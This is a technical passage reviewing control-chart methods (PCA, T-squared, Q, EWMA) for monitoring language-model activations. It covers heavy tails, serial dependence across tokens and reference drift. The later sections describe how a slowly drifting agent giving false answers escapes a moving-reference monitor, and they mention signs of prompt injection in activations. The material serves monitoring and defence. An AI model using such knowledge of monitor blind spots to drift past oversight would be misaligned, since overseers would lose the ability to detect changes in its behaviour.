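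They traced the difference to coordinates with a large, nearly constant value. Each feature starts as a random weighted sum of the coordinates and activates only if the sum is positive. A constant coordinate adds the same amount to the sum for every input, so if that amount is very negative, no input can activate the feature, and it is dead. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, the size of the mean relative to the variation predicted the share of dead features, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two kinds of dead feature. Subtracting the mean before training removed this cause.

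The largest coordinate in a language model can be of this constant kind. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they combine information across tokens. With softmax attention, one coordinate of the residual stream became dominant and stayed roughly constant across tokens. Setting it to zero at the input to attention raised perplexity by 2,765%, while replacing it with its mean raised perplexity by only 7.9%. The model evidently relies much more on the constant value than on the variation around it.

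Many published kurtosis figures pool all the coordinates, so they can be high even when no single coordinate is heavy-tailed. If one coordinate in 4,096 always had the same enormous value, the pooled excess kurtosis would be about 4,090, although that coordinate never varied. Only kurtosis calculated separately for each coordinate, or preferably for each score, is relevant to a control limit.

Spikes on particular tokens can raise the false alarm rate, but they do more harm to the chart's sensitivity. Suppose a coordinate varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10, except that it is 8,000 on the first token of every 500-token conversation. Its overall mean is 16, its standard deviation is about 358, and its excess kurtosis is nearly 500. Limits that assume a normal distribution and a false alarm rate of 0.001 lie about 1,180 either side of the mean. The first token of every conversation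 sets off an alarm, so the false alarm rate is 0.002, only twice the intended rate. But if the coordinate rises by 100, ten times its usual standard deviation, on all the other tokens, the chart gives no alarm on them.

### Would a different architecture help?

Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are a by-product of the transformer's design or something the model needs. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested one version of the by-product theory. In this version, the residual stream must hold both intermediate work and the final answer, so a model might create massive activations to keep something stable in a vector that every layer alters. Vemula split the stream into two parts. Layers could overwrite one part but only add to the other, and the model predicted from the add-only part alone.

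Massive activations returned in the protected part, in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, the dominant coordinate was 7.0 times the size of the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in a standard transformer. It was 3.4 times its average size on the first token, whereas the standard transformer's dominant coordinate was no larger there than elsewhere. When Vemula made the penalty for writing to the protected part six times heavier, the same coordinate became the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%.

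Vemula concludes that massive activations are probably functional. That may be right, but for a control chart, their size matters more than whether the pattern survives, and a ratio of 7 is mild. Normalising the vectors that attention compares reduced the ratio to 6.8 without a new architecture. *Softpick* (2025) replaced softmax with a version whose weights need not add up to 1. This reduced pooled kurtosis from 33,510 to 340 in a 340-million-parameter model, although the last layer kept its large values. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) removed the outliers from its models by changing both the softmax and the training algorithm.

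Engineers who monitor an existing model can't make such changes, but they may benefit from changes its developers made. The four Qwen3.5 models that Chen and colleagues measured have peaks below 1,000, far lower than those of most of the older Qwen models.

### Are scores nearly normal because they are sums?

The usual defence of normal limits is that a score adds up many coordinates, and sums tend towards a normal distribution. For *k* independent coordinates with equal weights and an excess kurtosis of *K* each, the effect is easy to calculate. Fourth cumulants (excess kurtosis times the squared variance) add up across independent variables. If each coordinate has variance σ², the sum has a fourth cumulant of *kK*σ⁴ and a variance of *k*σ². Dividing the first by the square of the second gives

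excess kurtosis of the sum = *kK*σ⁴/(*k*σ²)² = *K*/*k*

The table applies this to coordinates with an excess kurtosis of 30. The last column gives the false alarm rate if the score follows a t distribution with the kurtosis shown, but the control limits are set to give a rate of 0.001 for a normal distribution. Other distributions with the same kurtosis would give somewhat different rates.

| Coordinates in the component | Excess kurtosis of the score | False alarm rate |
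|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.007 |

The defence therefore works well for a dense component and badly for a sparse one. Unequal loadings weaken it further. With loadings *p*_j whose squares add up to 1, the score's excess kurtosis is *K* times the sum of the fourth powers, Σ*p*_j⁴. If one coordinate has a loading of 0.9 and 19 others have 0.1 each, the excess kurtosis is about 20, compared with 1.5 if all 20 loadings were equal.

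*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam et al., 2026) proves a similar result for the layers of a network. If a layer mixes *d* independent coordinates evenly, excess kurtosis shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*d*. But a residual stream carries each old coordinate forward and adds the new result to it, so the old kurtosis remains. In the paper's experiments, models with a residual stream developed heavy tails during training, while a model without one had an excess kurtosis of only 0.26 at layer 16. Removing the residual stream is not an easy fix, because the model without it needed special training methods and scored slightly lower on language tasks (43.5% against 45.2%).

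The defence is weak because it depends on the coordinates being independent, and principal components pick out coordinates that move together. If 20 coordinates all follow one heavy-tailed source, their sum has the same kurtosis as the source, and adding more such coordinates doesn't reduce it.

Simon and colleagues provide evidence that the coordinates are far from independent. They projected activations onto random directions, which produces scores that mix all the coordinates. The kurtosis of these projections had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the single coordinates. In one layer with an excess kurtosis of 1.11, the largest of 100,000 values along a typical random direction was 8.0 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4.3 for normal data. All the models have at least 384 coordinates, and if these were independent, a random projection would have an excess kurtosis below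 0.01. Some inputs must therefore be far from the mean in many coordinates at once, so summing the coordinates does not average out the heavy tails.

These figures come from the protein models ESM3 and ESM2, and language models could behave differently. Simon and colleagues also report an excess kurtosis below about 0.3 for most of the layers they studied. If the excess kurtosis of a language model's scores were also that low, the normal limits would give at most about twice as many false alarms as intended.

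Heavy tails make Q more variable even when the coordinates are independent. Q is a sum of squares, and the variance of a squared coordinate is (2 + *K*)σ⁴, compared with 2σ⁴ for a normal one. With *K* = 6, the standard deviation of Q doubles, however many coordinates it includes. For 4,096 independent coordinates that follow the t distribution above, Q would exceed its normal-theory limit on roughly 4% of observations instead of the intended 0.1%. Heavy tails therefore distort the Q limits much more than the limits for a single score. A sparse monitor depends heavily on the Q chart because most coordinates appear only in Q.

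### Components that settle on outliers

Heavy tails also affect which components the method finds, because principal components are chosen to maximize variance and massive spikes give a coordinate a large variance. The coordinate that is 8,000 on first tokens has a variance of about 128,000. By comparison, the first principal component of 20 ordinary coordinates, each with a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.9 with the others, has a variance of 1,810. A sparse method would give its first component a single non-zero loading, on the spiking coordinate, and the component's score would show little except whether a token was the first in its conversation.

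Li and Subramani found signs of this in real models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few ordinary principal components explained 90 or 95% of the variance, and these layers had coordinates with unusually large values. The variance was not concentrated this way in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, an engineer who followed the usual rule of keeping enough components to explain 70 to 90% of the variance would keep only a few, dominated by outliers, and leave nearly all other variation to the Q statistic.

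Such components would be easy to read because they would have nonzero loadings on only one or two coordinates, but a component that is easy to read isn't necessarily informative. Engineers should check whether a component's variance comes from many tokens or from a handful of spikes.

### Remedies

**Measured limits** give the intended false alarm rate whatever the shape of the distribution, as do the rank charts described earlier, but they can't restore the lost sensitivity or improve badly chosen components. Averaging many tokens before charting makes the tails lighter, but spikes on first tokens can make the average depend on conversation length. In the example, the average of the spiking coordinate is 8,000 times the share of tokens that come first in a conversation. If conversations shorten from 500 tokens to 400, the average rises from 16 to 20. Over 100,000 tokens, that is a shift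 of about 3.5 standard deviations, which is enough to trigger an alarm even if only conversation length has changed.

**Leaving out the first token** removes the spikes entirely in the example and has little downside, but massive activations can also occur on delimiters such as full stops, which would also need to be left out. Recording the first token separately is better than discarding it. Many models begin every text with the same special token, and its activations depend on no other token, so they should be identical in every conversation. If they change by more than rounding error, somebody has changed the model. This check serves the same purpose as the replay test described earlier without the extra work, though it would miss a new system prompt placed after that token.

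Standardising stops a coordinate from dominating the components merely because its scale is large. It doesn't make the tails lighter, because rescaling leaves kurtosis unchanged. The spikes also inflate the standard deviation used for scaling. Dividing the example's coordinate by 358 shrinks its ordinary variation to about 0.03, so the chart would barely respond to a real change in it. Engineers could instead divide by a robust measure of spread, which would be close to 10. But the spike would then be 800 and the coordinate's variance nearly 1,300, compared with 1 for the others, so the coordinate would dominate the components again.

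**Clipping** after robust scaling solves that problem. Replacing every value more than five robust standard deviations from the centre with the value at that boundary reduces the excess kurtosis in the example from nearly 500 to about 0.9. Each coordinate stays identifiable, so clipping suits sparse components. However, the chart can't detect changes beyond the boundary. Chen and colleagues found that instruction tuning mainly reduced the peaks in late layers, so the size of the peaks may reveal that somebody has changed a model. A separate chart of the largest unclipped value in each conversation would preserve that information.

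**Robust estimation** limits the influence of extreme observations on the components without altering the data. Capezza and colleagues estimate the centre and spread of each variable robustly, then find the components with ROBPCA, which is designed to withstand a large share of outlying observations. Nabhan and colleagues' method combines robust estimation with sparse loadings, and it did well on simulated inspection data. Both methods treat outliers in the reference sample as contamination, but spikes that occur in every conversation are part of normal operation. Robust components would describe the ordinary tokens well, but the chart would then raise an alarm at the start of every conversation. Engineers would still have to leave out or clip the tokens that spike.

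**Rotation** is popular in quantisation. It multiplies each activation vector by a matrix **R** that preserves lengths and angles, and changes the weights to compensate. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DartQuant*, show why the output stays the same:

**XW**ᵀ = (**XR**)(**R**ᵀ**W**ᵀ), because **RR**ᵀ = **I**

If **R** mixes 4,096 coordinates evenly, it spreads one value of 8,000 into 4,096 values of 125. Shao and colleagues report that rotated activations are close to normally distributed, with few outliers. Nazari and colleagues found that storing a softmax model's weights and activations in 4 bits raised perplexity by 98% without rotation and by 11% with it.

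Rotation is much less useful for control charts. Ordinary principal components rotate with the data, so every score, T-squared value and Q value stays the same unless engineers standardise the rotated coordinates. The first token is still 8,000 away from the others, and that distance is now spread across all the coordinates. Sparse components do change, but each rotated coordinate mixes all 4,096 original ones, so a list of 20 rotated coordinates would no longer identify 20 places in the model. Identifying those places was the reason for using sparse components.

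Rotation can also cause an alarm by itself. If a company replaces its model with a rotated and quantised version, every coordinate of the residual stream changes its meaning, even though the model's answers stay nearly the same. Engineers would have to undo the rotation before charting or collect a new reference sample.

The most promising combination for sparse charts is to record first tokens separately, scale the other values robustly, clip them, and estimate the control limits from data not used to find the components. Each step leaves the original coordinates identifiable. No one appears to have published a test of this combination on a language model.

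### A measurement that would settle the question

The studies above measure coordinates or random projections, whereas the control limits apply to component scores and Q. An engineer could check these directly by counting how often ordinary traffic exceeds the normal-theory limits:

1. Find ordinary and sparse components from one sample of normal traffic, at the layer to be charted.
2. Collect a second sample of a million tokens, with one token from a random position in each conversation, so that the observations are close to independent.
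3. Calculate the limits for a false alarm rate of 0.001 from the formulas, and count how many observations in the second sample exceed them on each score, on T-squared and on Q.
4. Repeat the whole procedure without first tokens, then with clipping.

If the formulas are right, about 1,000 observations should exceed each limit, give or take about 60. A count of 8,000 would match the t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Counting these observations is more reliable than estimating kurtosis, because a few extreme values dominate the average fourth power. For that t distribution, this average has infinite variance at any sample size.

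The engineer could then add a known shift to some coordinates in the second sample and compare how often each version of the chart detects it at the same false alarm rate. The difference between the versions would show how much the heavy tails reduce sensitivity and how much of that loss clipping recovers.

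## Does serial dependence break the control limits?

The formulas for the control limits assume independent observations, but tokens from the same conversation are not independent. A limit on single observations can still keep its intended false alarm rate, but a chart that accumulates evidence can give false alarms on a third of its observations.

### How dependent activations are

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that, in two language models, combinations of the previous 500 activation vectors explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector. Some of this would occur by chance, since 500 unrelated directions capture about 12% of random noise in 4,096 dimensions. The figure also overstates how well earlier vectors can predict the current one, because the method fits the combination to the current vector. Even so, 80% is far more than we would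 expect if tokens were independent.

The correlations also changed with position in the text, and later tokens took more dimensions to describe. Early and late tokens therefore follow different distributions, so a single control limit doesn't suit both. Suppose half of all tokens come early in a conversation, with a standard deviation of 1, and half come late, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A three-sigma limit based on the pooled tokens would flag about 0.01% of the early tokens and 1.1% of the late ones, so nearly all the false alarms would come from long conversations.

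In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured autocorrelation directly in every layer of five models, the largest of which was Gemma 2 9B. They centred the activation vectors at zero, scaled them to an average squared length of 1, then averaged the dot product of vectors a fixed number of tokens apart in the same text. Autocorrelation was higher in deeper layers, though less consistently so in Pythia-160M, the smallest model. It faded within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but in the deepest it levelled off and stayed level across the whole text.

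Subtracting each text's own mean vector removed that level part, so it is an offset that all the tokens of a text share rather than a slow decay. The remainder grew through the first half of the network and then stopped growing.

Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute the autocorrelation to features that stay active over many tokens. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features and counted how many consecutive tokens each one was active for. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run lengthened from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones, so most features are active only briefly, but some stay active for tens of tokens. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, the average run stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens. Across the model's 26 layers, average run length correlated with total autocorrelation at 0.86, and at 0.94 after they subtracted the text means.

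They then removed features from the activations during long runs and measured how much the autocorrelation within each run changed. The table gives their results on the Pile, a large public collection of texts.

| Model | One persistent feature removed | Three persistent features removed | All active features removed | One brief feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9% | −7.5% | −58.8% | 0.0% |
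| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2% | −6.2% | −53.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-160M | −12.2% | −18.0% | −43.7% | −0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | −4.4% | −5.6% | −68.1% | −0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.8% | −20.3% | −65.8% | −0.2% |

The comparison between brief and persistent features is not quite fair, because the brief ones were also smaller. In Gemma 2 9B, on another set of texts, a typical brief feature made up 0.29% of the vector's squared length, and a typical persistent one made up 1.2%. But a fourfold difference in size can't easily explain why removing the brief feature had practically no effect. The autocorrelation that remains after all active features are removed partly reflects what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

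In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found the same persistence along single features in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. After a feature became active, later activations stayed unusually high in its direction. The effect faded more slowly in real documents than in texts made of unrelated sentences, so it depends partly on the document's overall subject. The rate of fading varied widely between features.

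None of these studies measured the scores of principal components. The leading components may well be more autocorrelated than a typical coordinate, because they follow the directions with the most variance and persistent features tend to be large.

### Coordinates with different memories

Dependence can change the components themselves. Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *Impact of Autocorrelation on Principal Components and Their Use*, simulated two series in which each value is a multiple of the previous one plus a new random error:

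*x*_t = φ*x*_(t−1) + ε_t

When φ = 0, past values have no effect on the series, and when φ = 0.9, their effect fades slowly. The errors of the two series always had a correlation of 0.9, so both series received similar shocks. The principal components were computed from 500 simulated observations.

| φ of first series | φ of second series | True correlation of the series | Variance in first component |
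|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 95.4% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.39 | 70.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 95.5% |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.09 | 54.4% |

The correlations in the table follow from the formula

correlation = 0.9 × √[(1 − φ₁²)(1 − φ₂²)] / (1 − φ₁φ₂)

The correlation between two series stays at 0.9 if their memories are equally long but falls if they differ, because old events still affect the slower series after they have stopped affecting the other. In a similar simulation with five variables, the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance rose from two or three to as many as five. With all five components kept, there was no residual variance for the Q chart to measure.

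Activations probably resemble the unequal cases, because persistence varies so much between features. When a user pastes in some code, one coordinate might stay high until the code ends, while another reacts only to the first token of the code. The same event moves both, but they look almost unrelated across all tokens, so a sparse method could easily put them in different components.

T-squared and Q charts compare whole activation vectors with their normal spread, and components calculated from those vectors describe that spread correctly. Vanhatalo and Kulahci treat the correlation between the errors as the true structure and the rest as distortion, which seems too strong for these charts. The drawback of using components calculated from the whole vectors is that engineers need more of them and learn less from each.

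### Why false alarms can seem rarer

Vanhatalo and Kulahci also ran a T-squared chart on the simulated series, with the usual limit for independent data. They measured the average wait for a false alarm and the average wait for an alarm after the first series shifted by one standard deviation.

| φ of the two series | Observations to false alarm | Observations to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 402 | 6.3 |
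| 0.9 and 0.9 | 573 | 39.8 |
| 0.9 and −0.9 | 902 | 253.6 |

Serial dependence made the wait for a false alarm longer here because the alarms cluster, even though ignoring dependence is usually expected to cause false alarms. Suppose a score with φ = 0.9 reaches 3.3 standard deviations, just beyond a three-sigma limit. The next score has an expected value of 2.97 and a standard deviation of only 0.44 around it, so it has nearly a 50% chance of exceeding the limit too. The share of normal observations beyond the limit is still about 0.27%, because the limit is set from the overall spread, which includes the effect of persistence. The same number of alarms therefore occurs in fewer bursts, with longer gaps between them.

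The average run length therefore no longer equals one divided by the false alarm rate. In the earlier example of a busy service, the thousand false alarms a day might come from only a few hundred conversations. If engineers investigate each burst of alarms once, they can set a lower control limit.

Clustering also delays detection. If the score happens to be low when a shift occurs, it will probably stay low for a while. This explains the longer delay when both series have φ = 0.9, since the correlation between them is the same as for independent data. When the coefficients are 0.9 and −0.9, most of the extra delay arises because the two series are almost uncorrelated, so a shift in one alone doesn't stand out as it would if they normally moved together. For larger shifts, autocorrelation made little difference.

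Serial dependence does break the limits if engineers estimate the spread from the differences between consecutive observations, as the school bus chart did. Consecutive tokens resemble each other, so these differences understate the spread. With φ = 0.9, the estimated standard deviation is 0.32 times the true one, and "three-sigma" limits would flag 34% of normal observations.

*The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T-2 Control Chart* (2015), also by Vanhatalo and Kulahci, compares the two ways of estimating the covariance matrix. The target was one false alarm every 370 observations. In one simulation with fairly mild dependence, the usual estimate gave one false alarm every 429 observations, and the estimate from differences gave one every 46. In a simulation with stronger dependence, the usual estimate gave one every 423 observations, and the estimate from differences gave one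 every 21.

Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025), in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*, also found that false alarms multiplied as dependence grew. Their chart was designed for independent data, so it doesn't allow for the extra variance that dependence creates. The two sets of results don't conflict, because whether limits keep their false alarm rate depends on whether they are based on the full spread of the data.

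### How much 500 tokens are worth

Averages are much more vulnerable than single observations. If observations *k* steps apart have a correlation of ρ_k, the variance of the average of *n* observations is

variance of the average = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − *k*/*n*)ρ_k]

The sum runs from *k* = 1 to *n* − 1, and the bracket equals 1 for independent observations. Dividing *n* by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean equally well. If the correlation is 0.9 at one step, 0.81 at two and so on, the bracket approaches (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 for long series. A 500-token answer then has an effective sample size of about 26.

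The shared offset that Cagnetta and Acevedo found is worse, because it doesn't fade as tokens get further apart. Suppose the correlation between any two tokens of a conversation is only 0.1. The bracket is then 1 + 0.1 × (*n* − 1), so 500 tokens carry as much information as 9.8 independent ones, and 5,000 tokens as much as 10.0. Once a conversation is reasonably long, only sampling more conversations can add much information.

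Treating the tokens as independent would put the control limits far too close to the mean. With φ = 0.9, nearly half of 500-token averages would fall outside three-sigma limits calculated this way. An EWMA (a running average of recent observations) with a weight of 0.1 on the latest token would have a standard deviation 0.71 times that of a single score, compared with the 0.23 calculated earlier for independent data. If the limits were based on 0.23, about 33% of EWMA values would fall outside them even without drift.

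Abeto and Lansangan (2016), in *SPCR-Based Control Chart for Autocorrelated Processes with High Dimensional Exogenous Variables*, saw the same problem in simulations with φ = 0.6. On stable series of 204 observations, an ordinary EWMA chart gave an average of 40 false alarms in one version of the simulation and 52 in another. The EWMA chart's performance varied greatly from series to series, and it often gave fewer false alarms than their proposed chart.

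Dependence also makes measured limits less precise. Suppose a hundred reference tokens lie beyond the limit. The sampling error in that count would be about 10% if each token came from a different conversation, but about 45% if the tokens came in equal bursts from five conversations. Engineers should therefore judge a reference sample by its number of conversations.

### One vector per conversation

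The simplest remedy is to chart one vector per conversation. Conversations from different users are nearly independent, though people return and traffic changes during the day. Engineers could use the vector from one random token or average the vectors from all the tokens. Averaging is more sensitive to lasting shifts. In the example with a correlation of 0.1 between tokens, the average of 500 tokens has a standard deviation 0.32 times that of a single token, so a shift of half a standard deviation in every token shifts the average by about 1.6 of its own standard deviations.

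No time-series model is necessary, because the covariance matrix of the averages, measured across conversations, already includes the dependence within each conversation. Averaging also preserves attribution, since each entry of the averaged vector still corresponds to one coordinate.

However, the conversations have to be comparable. Short conversations have noisier averages, and early tokens differ from late ones, so averaging the same range of positions in each, such as tokens 100 to 300, would be safer. The main weakness of averaging is that it hides brief events. A coordinate that jumps by 20 standard deviations on one token moves a 500-token average by only 0.04 standard deviations. The chart also can't signal drift until there is enough of the conversation to average.

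### Resampling whole conversations

Engineers who want to keep charting every token can leave the chart alone and change how they set its limit. Block resampling does this without a model of the dependence:

1. Divide the reference sample into blocks, here whole conversations.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and join them into a long artificial stream.
3. Run the chart on the stream and record how long it takes to give a false alarm.
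4. Repeat this many times, and adjust the limit until the average wait matches the target.

The tokens inside each block keep their order, so the dependence between them is preserved. Shorter blocks would break up the offset that runs through a whole text. The method works for EWMA and CUSUM charts as well as for T-squared and Q, and it doesn't affect attribution because the charted values stay the same. But it corrects only the false alarms. An EWMA chart with a limit wide enough for dependent tokens will take longer to detect drift than the run lengths for independent data.

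Vanhatalo and Kulahci tried something similar by simulating from a known model and adjusting the T-squared limit. This worked fairly well with two variables but gave too many false alarms with five highly autocorrelated variables. Their calculation treated successive T-squared values as independent, which they recognise is wrong. Counting the waits directly, as in step 3, avoids this assumption.

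### Charting forecast errors

The best-known remedy in process control is to remove the dependence before charting. Engineers fit a time-series model that predicts each observation from earlier ones, then chart the forecast errors, which are independent if the model is right. This chart differs from a Q chart, which involves no forecasting.

The forecasts adapt to a shift, which makes the shift harder to detect. Suppose a coordinate with φ = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1 shifts permanently by 1. The first forecast doesn't account for the shift, so the error rises by 1, which is 2.3 times the errors' standard deviation of 0.44. The next forecast starts from a shifted value and already includes 90% of the change. From then on, the errors are only 0.1 higher than before, or 0.23 standard deviations. If the chart misses the shift at the first error, it may take very long to detect it.

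Vanhatalo and Kulahci found that forecast-error charts performed best overall, with exceptions that fit this explanation. The table gives the average number of observations to an alarm in their simulation with stronger dependence. They knew the true time-series model, which engineers would have to estimate in practice.

| Shift, in standard deviations | T-squared, usual limit | T-squared, adjusted limit | Forecast errors |
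|---|---|---|---|
| None | 423 | 370 | 391 |
| 0.5 in the first variable only | 24 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.5 in both variables | 260 | 218 | 355 |
| 1 in both variables | 97 | 86 | 240 |

In this simulation, each new value is 0.2 times the variable's own previous value plus 0.5 times the other variable's previous value. Shared movements therefore persist with a coefficient of 0.7, and the forecasts absorb 70% of an equal shift in both variables. Movements in opposite directions don't persist this way, so a shift in only one variable leaves a clear forecast error.

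Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues argue against charting forecast errors at all. They took samples of several consecutive observations, assumed that separate samples were independent, and charted each sample's mean using a covariance matrix that accounted for dependence within the sample. In one case, both variables had φ = 0.7 and their errors had a correlation of 0.9. With samples of three observations, their chart took an average of 95.4 samples to detect a shift, compared with 227.9 for the forecast-error chart. With samples of 15, the figures were 33.8 and 49.4. This set-up closely resembles separate conversations made of dependent tokens, so the results favour charting one vector per conversation over charting forecast errors.

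A further objection to forecast-error charts is that, in language models, the most predictable part of an activation includes the subject, language and style of the conversation. Changes in these are a large part of what a drift monitor should detect. Luo and colleagues found that signs of a prompt injection stayed detectable in their slowest features over long contexts. A forecast-error chart would largely discard that signal after the first few tokens.

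Forecasting can also make it harder to identify which variable shifted. If only the first variable in the simulation above shifts, by 1, the forecast errors are 0.8 in the first variable and −0.5 in the second once the forecasts have adapted. A full model of this kind for 4,096 coordinates would need 16.8 million coefficients for each previous time step it uses, and these could spread a shift in one coordinate to the errors in others.

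A model that predicts each coordinate only from its own past avoids this. Luo and colleagues do something comparable with features. Their autoencoder learns one persistence coefficient *λ* for each feature and updates a running state:

state_t = *λ* × state_(t−1) + (1 − *λ*) × activation_t

Each feature carries forward only its own past, so a change can still be traced to that feature. The autoencoder in *Priors in Time* instead uses attention over the whole context to split an activation into a predictable part and a new part, which makes it closer to a full forecasting model. Luo and colleagues report that the autoencoder adds about a billion parameters, compared with about 16,000 for theirs, and still reconstructs activations less accurately. Neither group built a control chart.

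### Adding the past as extra variables

In dynamic principal component analysis (PCA), engineers keep past values in the data instead of subtracting them. They add lagged copies of every variable, so that each observation contains the current vector and one or more earlier ones, and then compute components and charts as usual.

Dynamic PCA can reveal changes that no single vector shows. Suppose a coordinate with φ = 0.9 jumps from −1.5 to 1.5 standard deviations from one observation to the next. The jump is unusual even though both values are ordinary, and the T-squared value for the pair is 45, against a limit of 13.8 for a false alarm rate of 0.001. Dynamic PCA could therefore detect a model update that made some features switch on and off more abruptly, even if their averages stayed the same.

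Vanhatalo and Kulahci point out that the components are still autocorrelated after adding lagged variables, so the control limits still need correcting. They also warn that the extra variables make the model harder to interpret and the cause of a fault harder to identify. With two lags, 4,096 coordinates become 12,288 variables. A sparse component with 20 loadings might then cover only seven coordinates at slightly different times, so an alarm would identify fewer coordinates. The choice of copy could also be arbitrary, since neighbouring copies are nearly interchangeable.

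### Predicting one output from sparse components

Abeto and Lansangan combine sparse components with a model of serial dependence, but they monitor a single output. They compute sparse components from many input variables and use them to predict the output, with an autoregressive model for the errors. The centre line of the chart follows the prediction. To set the limits, they repeatedly draw random samples of the prediction errors and average the extreme percentiles across the samples.

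Their chart gave an average of 2.39 false alarms per series, compared with 23.79 for EWMA. This average makes the chart look better than it is, because it hardly changed between series of 30 and 204 observations. In the shortest series, the false alarm rate was therefore about 8%, while the percentiles imply 0.27%. This is probably because the limits are averaged over resamples of the series' own errors, so the largest and smallest errors nearly always fall outside them and produce about two alarms whatever the length. Resampling individual errors would also be wrong if the errors were still serially dependent.

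Engineers could use this design to chart a model's refusal rate or answer length, with activations as the inputs. An alarm would then mean that the behaviour no longer matched the prediction from the activations. This could help detect a change in the later layers, which a chart of earlier activations would miss. But the sparse loadings would list the coordinates that normally predict the behaviour, and an alarm could occur without any of them having moved. If the activations drifted and the behaviour changed as predicted, the chart would not raise an alarm.

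### Choosing a remedy

For slow drift in traffic, using one vector per conversation seems the best starting point because it needs the fewest assumptions and keeps every coordinate identifiable. No published study appears to have compared these remedies on a language model's activations. The first step is to measure how much of each component score's variance lies between conversations rather than within them. If even a tenth does, extra tokens from the same conversation soon stop helping, but if almost none does, short batches of tokens would work nearly as well and detect drift sooner.

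The second step is a trial with known changes. Engineers could split normal traffic by conversation into a reference set and a test set, then use the reference set to tune every chart to the same number of false bursts per thousand conversations. They would then add three kinds of change to copies of the test set: a small shift in 20 coordinates on every token, a large shift in the same coordinates on five tokens per conversation, and a change in how long those coordinates stay active. Charts of per-conversation averages should detect the small shift soonest and miss most of the large shifts. Dynamic PCA should do best on the change in how long the coordinates stay active.

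For each alarm, the trial should also record how many of the 20 altered coordinates are among the chart's 20 highest-ranked. A forecast-error chart that raised alarms sooner but ranked the wrong coordinates highest would be a poor choice for engineers who need to know which coordinates changed.

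## Should the reference for normal traffic be fixed or updated?

Every chart described so far compares new activations with a reference sample, but the topics users ask about change over time. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from between January and September 2025. On desktop computers, work and careers overtook technology as the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends. Some changes lasted longer, with programming much more common in January than in September.

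A reference sample that covers several whole weeks includes the daily and weekly cycles, though these widen the control limits. It can't include later trends, so harmless ones will eventually set off alarms if engineers keep the reference fixed. But if they keep updating it with recent traffic, a fault can become part of the reference.

### A group of agents that learns

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tried both options on a simulated group of five AI agents, each a language model with a memory. The agents asked one another questions from a list of 50 and stored the replies. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, so the agents had to keep learning. The researchers charted the agents' answers, not their activations. They converted the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning),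 measured the distances between the embeddings, and reduced these distances to one number per time step for the whole group.

The number drifted downwards and repeatedly crossed the lower limit when the limits were fixed using steps 100 to 300, although the agents were only learning. It stayed mostly within the limits when they were based on the previous 200 steps.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving false answers. When the change took 10 steps, the moving chart gave several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the charted number, which stayed mostly within them. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly and did not recover.

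A moving reference can miss a large drift if it is slow. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean rises by 0.005 with each observation. After 600 observations, a new observation has a 50% chance of exceeding a fixed three-sigma upper limit. With a moving window of 200 observations, the window's mean stays only about 0.5 below the current mean, so the chart flags about 0.5% of observations, compared with 0.3% when there is no drift. This rate is no higher after 2,000 observations, when the mean has risen by ten standard deviations.

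Alarms for a sudden shift also stop quickly. If the mean jumps by three standard deviations, the first observation has a 50% chance of exceeding the limit. Twenty observations later, the chance is 9%. After 100, it is about 0.005%, lower than if the mean had not shifted, because the window now contains both levels and its standard deviation has risen to 1.8 times the original. However large the jump, three-sigma alarms mostly stop once new observations make up a tenth of the window. Helm and colleagues state that a large shift raises the alarm rate until the window contains only observations from after the shift, but they do not account for this rise in the standard deviation.

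If the reference is a moving window, the alarm rate provably returns to normal once a shift fills the window, because adding the same amount to every value in the window and to the newest observation leaves the comparison between them unchanged. A CUSUM chart has the same weakness if its reference moves.

Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate changes and detect every hostile one. They expect this to hold even for monitors with access to activations, but call that an open question. The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that uses only the charted number, since legitimate and hostile changes can produce identical values. Engineers usually have more information, such as which product a conversation came from and whether anyone has released an update.

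### When the reference is too narrow

Some alarms that seem to come from an outdated reference occur because the reference was never representative. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied four classifiers that score how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The monitor measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference sample of the same size. Leong set the limits so that roughly 3% of unshifted streams would exceed them.

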